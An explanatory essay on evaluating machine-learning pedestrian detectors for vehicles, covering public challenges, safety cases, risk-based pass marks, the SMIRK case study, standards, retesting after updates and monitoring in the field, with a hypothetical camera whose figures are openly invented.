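A manufacturer has an interest in passing its own test. The organisers of a challenge usually don't care which entry wins, and they hold the correct labels. They also test every system on the same images under the same rules. If two manufacturers each report a miss rate of 0.3 percent from their own tests, nobody can tell whose camera is better, because one may have filmed easier streets. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) defends contests with evidence from ImageNet and Kaggle, where models mostly kept their order on new data. That is a strong argument for using challenges to compare systems, but not for relying on the failure rates they report.

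Challenges also spread the cost of finding rare scenes. WildDash2 contains street images from over 150 countries, which few companies would collect themselves, and a small manufacturer can test its detector on them for almost nothing.

Rankings influence developers, so organisers can also use them to improve safety. In the BRAVO Challenge, which tests the reliability of street-scene segmentation, the overall score is the harmonic mean of the scores for labelling the scene and detecting unknown objects. A system with 0.90 on the first and 0.30 on the second gets 0.45, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.60, so a team can't win by neglecting unknown objects. The 2025 edition added a track for models trained on synthetic images, according to UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* page.

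Some entries have become products. Reinke and colleagues mention MammoScreen, software for reading mammograms that began as an entry in a public challenge. The challenge helped identify a promising method, which its developers then worked on further. The US Food and Drug Administration later made a separate decision to clear the product for clinical use.

A bad result in a challenge is often more informative than a good one. If the invented camera's detector came first overall but did badly in fog, the manufacturer would have a specific problem to investigate, and the high rank would not make up for it. The manufacturer could enter the detector early in development, stage foggy scenes with its own camera to see whether the failures recur, and use the open collection to fix them. The closed scenes would stay unused until the developers had finished.

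## From test results to a decision to deploy

Suppose the testers run the final version of the invented camera once on 3,000 closed scenes. It misses six of 1,800 pedestrians, including four of the 60 on rainy nights. The manufacturer now has to decide whether to sell the camera and for which conditions, so it needs to know what miss rate would be low enough and how far it can trust the test.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

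Engineers answer these questions in a safety case. Its claims are statements that could turn out to be false, such as "outside rainy nights, the camera misses at most 0.5 percent of pedestrians". Its evidence consists of test results, records and analyses, such as the result that the camera missed 2 of 1,740 pedestrians in those conditions. Its arguments explain why the evidence supports the claims. In this example, the engineers have to argue that the scenes were independent, that the developers hadn't seen them, that the annotators marked every pedestrian, and that the car will run the software that was tested. If the annotators overlooked people in the dark, the result no longer supports the claim, even if the testers counted correctly.

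*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for safety cases about machine learning. Its six stages are defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing data, training the model, verifying it, and putting it into the larger system. Each stage ends with an argument and the documents that support it. AMLAS covers only the learned component and takes the acceptable risk for the whole system as given, so the manufacturer has to decide that level of risk first.

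### From an acceptable risk to a pass mark

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for setting the acceptable risk: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the views of people who know the setting, such as experts and users. The European Commission's regulation on fully automated vehicles gives an indicative figure of one death in 10 million hours of operation, but lets manufacturers justify a different measure.

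The manufacturer of the hypothetical camera decides to allow at most one serious injury from missed detections per 5 million hours of city driving. Most misses hurt nobody, so the manufacturer also has to estimate how often a miss would lead to an injury.

| Quantity | Invented figure | Possible evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies, in which a pedestrian is in the car's path and the driver hasn't reacted | 1 in 10,000 hours | Accident statistics, driving logs |
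| Share of emergencies in which timely braking would prevent a serious injury | 80% | Track tests, simulation |
| Share of the pedestrians missed by the camera that a second sensor also misses | 50% | Scenes recorded with both sensors |

One injury in 5 million hours is 2 × 10^-7 per hour, so the highest acceptable miss rate is

2 × 10^-7 / (10^-4 × 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

The manufacturer has to defend each of these figures. If drivers rely on the system and pay less attention, emergencies might become twice as common, and the pass mark would fall to 0.25 percent. Hawkins and colleagues accept that a human fallback or a second sensor can ease the requirement on the learned component, but they warn about automation bias, people's tendency to trust a machine too much. The 50 percent also has to come from scenes where the camera failed, because spray or a black coat may cause both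 sensors to fail.

If the car had worse brakes, timely braking would prevent less than 80 percent of injuries, and the formula would allow the camera to miss more people. The manufacturer therefore needs a separate limit for injuries that occur even though the camera detects the pedestrian. With these figures, there would be one such injury in 50,000 hours, a hundred times the rate that the target allows for missed detections.

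The 0.5 percent is an average over all emergencies, and some conditions contribute more than their share. Drivers also overlook people on rainy nights, so suppose 10 percent of emergencies happen then, although only 5 percent of scenes do. The camera's weighted miss rate is

0.10 × 6.67% + 0.90 × 0.115% = 0.77%,

which is too high. In all other conditions, the upper limit on the miss rate at 95 percent confidence is 0.36 percent. If the true rate is that high, the camera can miss at most about 1.7 percent of pedestrians on rainy nights. To support that limit, the testers would need about 175 new rainy-night scenes without a miss. (Each limit has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so the combined claim has at least 90 percent confidence.)

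This pass mark applies to a whole encounter with a pedestrian. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a detector only has to be right in 80 percent of images, because the car uses the majority result from several consecutive images. If it used five images and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94 percent of the time. But errors in consecutive images usually aren't independent, so the manufacturer should measure the miss rate per encounter directly.

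### A fragment of the camera's safety case

The table shows part of the camera's safety case. Two teams have listed its hazards independently, and all the figures are invented.

| Claim | Evidence | Gap or restriction |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard list is nearly complete | The teams listed 46 hazards between them, and their overlap suggests about four are missing | Engineers keep adding hazards after release |
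| The test set covers the list | 44 of the 46 hazards occur in it (96%) | No cracked windscreens or flashing blue lights |
| Outside rainy nights, the camera misses at most 0.5% of pedestrians | 2 of 1,740 missed, upper limit 0.36% | Supported |
| On rainy nights, it misses at most 1.7% | 4 of 60 missed, upper limit 14.6% | Not supported |
| It detects pedestrians against a low sun through a smeared windscreen | 0 of 3 missed, upper limit 63% | Too few scenes, so the car must detect smears and wash the glass |
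| It signals when it can't see the street | 141 of 150 negative scenes | Engineers study the nine failures before release |

The supported claim holds only if pedestrians in emergencies are no harder to detect than those in the test. The table leaves out this assumption, which may be false. A driver who hasn't reacted may have missed the pedestrian for the same reason as the camera, such as glare or a dark coat. The testers should therefore report separate results for pedestrians who step into the car's path, especially from behind parked cars.

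Ruling out operation in darkness with rain makes sense for a driverless shuttle with this camera, because the operator can keep it in the depot. In a car with a driver, turning off automatic braking on rainy nights would probably do harm. The camera detected 56 of the 60 pedestrians on those nights, and without it the car wouldn't brake automatically for any of them. Unless the system also brakes for pedestrians who aren't there, the manufacturer should leave it on and tell drivers not to rely on it on rainy nights.

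### What standards and laws require of test data

ISO 21448 covers hazardous behaviour in road vehicles that have no fault. In the standard, a triggering condition is one that sets off such behaviour. Willers and colleagues explain that a triggering condition causes harm by exposing a weakness already in the system. For the invented camera, the triggering condition might be a low sun, and the weakness might be a sensor that can't record very bright and very dark areas at once.

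As Borg and colleagues describe it, engineers assess each risk and look for the conditions that trigger it. If the risk is too high, they change the system, then test it in the hazardous scenarios they know about. They then search for unknown ones and add any they find to the known list. Finally, they estimate how likely a car is to meet a hazardous scenario that nobody has found, and accept the risk if it is small enough. The engineers have to decide what counts as small enough. The manufacturer can use its hazard quotas to test the known scenarios, and random drives and simulator searches to look for unknown ones. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, add that the 2022 edition of the standard requires test data that approximate the real world well but gives no practical guidance on collecting them.

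ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. Abbaspour and colleagues base a dataset life cycle on it, from collection and annotation to curation and maintenance. They turn the required properties of a dataset into measurable targets, because existing standards offer only high-level guidance. Under this approach, the manufacturer of the invented camera could require 150 scenes with a badly smeared windscreen, but it would have to justify that number itself.

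The European Union Aviation Safety Agency is more explicit about the steps. According to Stefani and colleagues, developers must specify how complete and representative their training, validation and test data need to be, and where the data come from. They must later show that the data meet those requirements, but the agency doesn't set a numerical threshold. It suggests statistical methods such as the chi-squared test, which Stefani and colleagues found unsuitable for large datasets. A large enough sample makes even a harmless difference statistically significant. For example, if the target is 30 percent night scenes and a dataset has 29 percent, it passes with 3,000 independent scenes but fails with 300,000.

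UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case but sets no pass marks for the product's performance. For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors, and Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Neither article gives a general figure, and neither applies directly to cars, which come under the EU's separate vehicle-approval laws. However, the Commission has to take these requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI in vehicles.

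Two manufacturers could therefore follow the same standards and choose very different pass marks. An assessor has to check the reasoning behind each pass mark as well as whether the system met it.

### A complete example: SMIRK

Borg and colleagues used AMLAS to write a safety case for SMIRK, their simulated braking system, and published all 34 documents that AMLAS prescribes. The safety case shows how much work even a very simple operational design domain requires, and that a system can meet its overall limits and still have a weakness in one subset.

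The 20 data requirements for SMIRK fall into four groups taken from *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (2019): relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy. Relevant data suit the intended use, so images of German road signs would be unsuitable for a system for British roads. To be complete, SMIRK's data must include pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres and at every speed up to 15 km/h. Balance includes age and gender. Accuracy requires, for example, that the box around a pedestrian contain the whole person and be at most 10 percent larger than necessary in any dimension.

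The simulator offered eight human figures, and the team ran each through 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances. They used three figures for training, two for internal tests and three for final verification: a woman in business clothes, a boy and a male construction worker. One project partner developed the model, and engineers from another led the verification. They scored the model on the full set and on eight subsets: near, far, running, walking, partly visible, male, female and child.

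SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar images compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around a detected object, then rejects the object if the reconstruction differs too much from the original. The table shows the final results with and without the filter.

| Requirement | Limit | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
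| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

Without the filter, SMIRK has too many false positives. Borg and colleagues conclude that it meets every requirement with the filter, but the last row contradicts this. The written requirement is that 99 percent of sequences have no more than one miss, which allows 1 percent to fail. The researchers instead compare the 2.3 percent with a limit of 3 percent. They don't explain the difference, which may be a mistake, but an assessor would have to ask which limit is right.

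The filter also increased misses, which the overall rates obscure. It removed 307 false positives within 80 metres but added 2,762 missed images, all within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent. Of these, 2,546 were in the male subset, where misses rose from 54 to 2,600, or from 0.08 to 3.8 percent. In the female subset, misses rose only from 74 to 87. The only man in the verification data is the construction worker, and the training data included nobody in work clothes, so the filter probably rejected him as unlike the training data. Once the filter has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object for the rest of the encounter. Borg and colleagues report these figures but don't discuss the increase.

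The researchers applied the 7 percent limit only to the overall result. SMIRK with its filter missed 22 percent of the people in the subset who were partly outside the picture because they were entering or leaving the camera's view. No subset covers someone half hidden by an object such as a parked van.

The pass marks have little connection to risk. Borg and colleagues took the 93 percent pass mark from AMLAS, where it only illustrates what a requirement might look like, and then checked that SMIRK could reach it. They did not calculate how many injuries would result from missing 7 percent of pedestrians.

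The researchers report other gaps. Apart from moving clouds, the simulated scenes barely vary. Every pedestrian has the same radar signature, all the children are boys, and the objects that SMIRK must not brake for are simple shapes such as cubes and pyramids. The filter is unreliable within 10 metres, so it is switched off there. The industrial partners were so worried about liability that the team removed most records of who had contributed what, a compromise that the researchers say weakens their work. They warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

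### Fixed track tests and broad image tests

Regulators usually test emergency braking on a closed track. A car drives at a set speed towards a dummy, and testers record whether it stops in time. Unlike a test on images, a track test includes the brakes, the tyres and the delays between detection and braking. But each run takes time, so a track test covers few conditions.

SMIRK's results include a simulated version of each kind of test. Besides the image tests, the team ran the whole system through 25 fixed scenarios with a pedestrian, chosen from 2,430 combinations of conditions so that every pair occurred at least once. SMIRK started braking at the first opportunity in all 25 but still hit the pedestrian in two. In one of them, a pedestrian 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and braking barely reduced the car's speed before the collision. The image tests couldn't have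 revealed this problem, because SMIRK detected the pedestrian in time to meet its requirements.

The 25 fixed scenarios did not expose the filter's problem with the construction worker. He appears in four of them, and SMIRK braked for him each time. That is the likely result if the filter rejects him in only a small share of encounters.

Developers can also tune a system to a fixed test, because they know the speeds, the distances and what the dummy looks like. They might train the network on hundreds of pictures of the dummy, which would improve the test result without helping the system detect real people. Checking each version against the official test during development can have the same effect.

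The SMIRK team repeated its fixed scenarios with every number changed at random by up to 10 percent, and SMIRK passed again. This helps detect tuning to exact values, but the changes were small, and the human figures and the landscape stayed the same. A regulator could vary the test more by publishing the range of conditions and drawing the speed, clothing and background from it at random on the day. Suppose a car with the invented camera stops in all 20 runs of the published test but in only 15 of 20 with a different coat and street. Chance would rarely produce such a gap, so probably either the developers fitted the system to the published test or the new conditions are harder. Testers can find out which by running other cars through both versions.

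A fixed test is still useful as a legal minimum, because every manufacturer faces the same conditions and anyone with a track can repeat it. The manufacturer of the invented camera can also use track runs to estimate how often timely braking prevents an injury, and get the miss rate for each hazard from the image tests.

### What to test again after an update

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to follow the same deployment process for every update as for the first release, but which tests developers need to repeat depends on what has changed.

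| Change | Evidence that may still hold | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New network weights | Tests of the braking software | All subsets, on new closed scenes |
| New filter or confidence threshold | The network's raw outputs | All subsets, with the complete system |
| New lens, sensor or mounting | Tests of the braking software | New recordings with the changed camera |
| New braking software | Detections in single images | Timing of the third detection, track tests |
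| Sale in another country | Results for conditions both countries share | Hazard list, exposure figures, local scenes |

SMIRK's filter shows why the second row includes all subsets. Adding the filter didn't alter the network, but it made misses in the male subset 48 times as common. A team that tested the filter only on the unfamiliar objects it was meant to handle would have seen an improvement.

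After retraining, the testers should compare the two versions scene by scene as well as in total. Suppose an update fixes five of the camera's six misses but causes four new ones. The total falls from six to five, but the system now misses four pedestrians that the old version detected. The developers need to find out what those four scenes have in common before they release the update. The old closed scenes can reveal these new misses, but the testers have to measure the updated version's miss rate on new scenes.

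Before an update takes control of the brakes, the manufacturer can also install it as a shadow deployment. The new version runs in customers' cars and records when it would have braked, while the old version still controls the brakes. The manufacturer can safely find unnecessary braking on real streets this way, but it learns less about missed pedestrians, because emergencies are rare and it may not know that a pedestrian was there.

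Even without an update, old test results can become less relevant. Willers and colleagues point out that the world changes after a network is trained, for example when new vehicles come onto the market. Sensors also age, and cameras sit at slightly different angles in different cars. The manufacturer should therefore regularly record a small set of new scenes, including some filmed by cameras that have been on the road for several years.

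### Checking the safety case against real driving

A car can monitor some of the assumptions in its safety case. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector approved only for daylight. The car measures the light and returns control to the driver if it becomes too dark. The car with the invented camera could use its wipers and light sensor to recognise a rainy night and warn the driver. Sahu and Carlan recommend such monitors for inputs that the test set doesn't cover. They suggest measuring the remaining risk by the failures that the monitor lets through.

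Developers can also retrain the network on failures from cars in use. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, Waymo uses a separate model to flag poor driving in more than 100 million autonomous miles. But a developer can learn only from errors that someone or something notices. If the invented camera misses a woman on the kerb and the car drives past her without incident, the log may contain no sign of the error. The manufacturer can find more of these misses by saving scenes in which the driver brakes hard but the camera has detected nobody, or in which the camera and the second sensor give different results. It also needs people to check randomly chosen scenes for pedestrians that both sensors and the driver missed.

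When an accident happens, the engineers should check whether its cause is on the hazard list and which claims in the safety case it contradicts. A single injury may contradict none of them. If 100,000 cars each drive 300 hours a year in cities, the target of one serious injury in 5 million hours allows an average of six a year. If missed detections led to 12 in one year, the manufacturer should doubt the safety case, because a camera that exactly met the target would lead to 12 or more in only about 2 percent of years. The manufacturer shouldn't wait for such a count before investigating, since one accident may reveal a fault that engineers can fix.

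Driving logs can also undermine the safety case without any accident. Suppose they show that emergencies happen three times in 10,000 hours rather than once. The pass mark falls from 0.5 percent to 0.17 percent, and the camera's upper limit of 0.36 percent now exceeds it, even though the camera and its test results haven't changed. The manufacturer would have to improve the camera, collect enough new scenes to support the stricter pass mark, or withdraw the claim.
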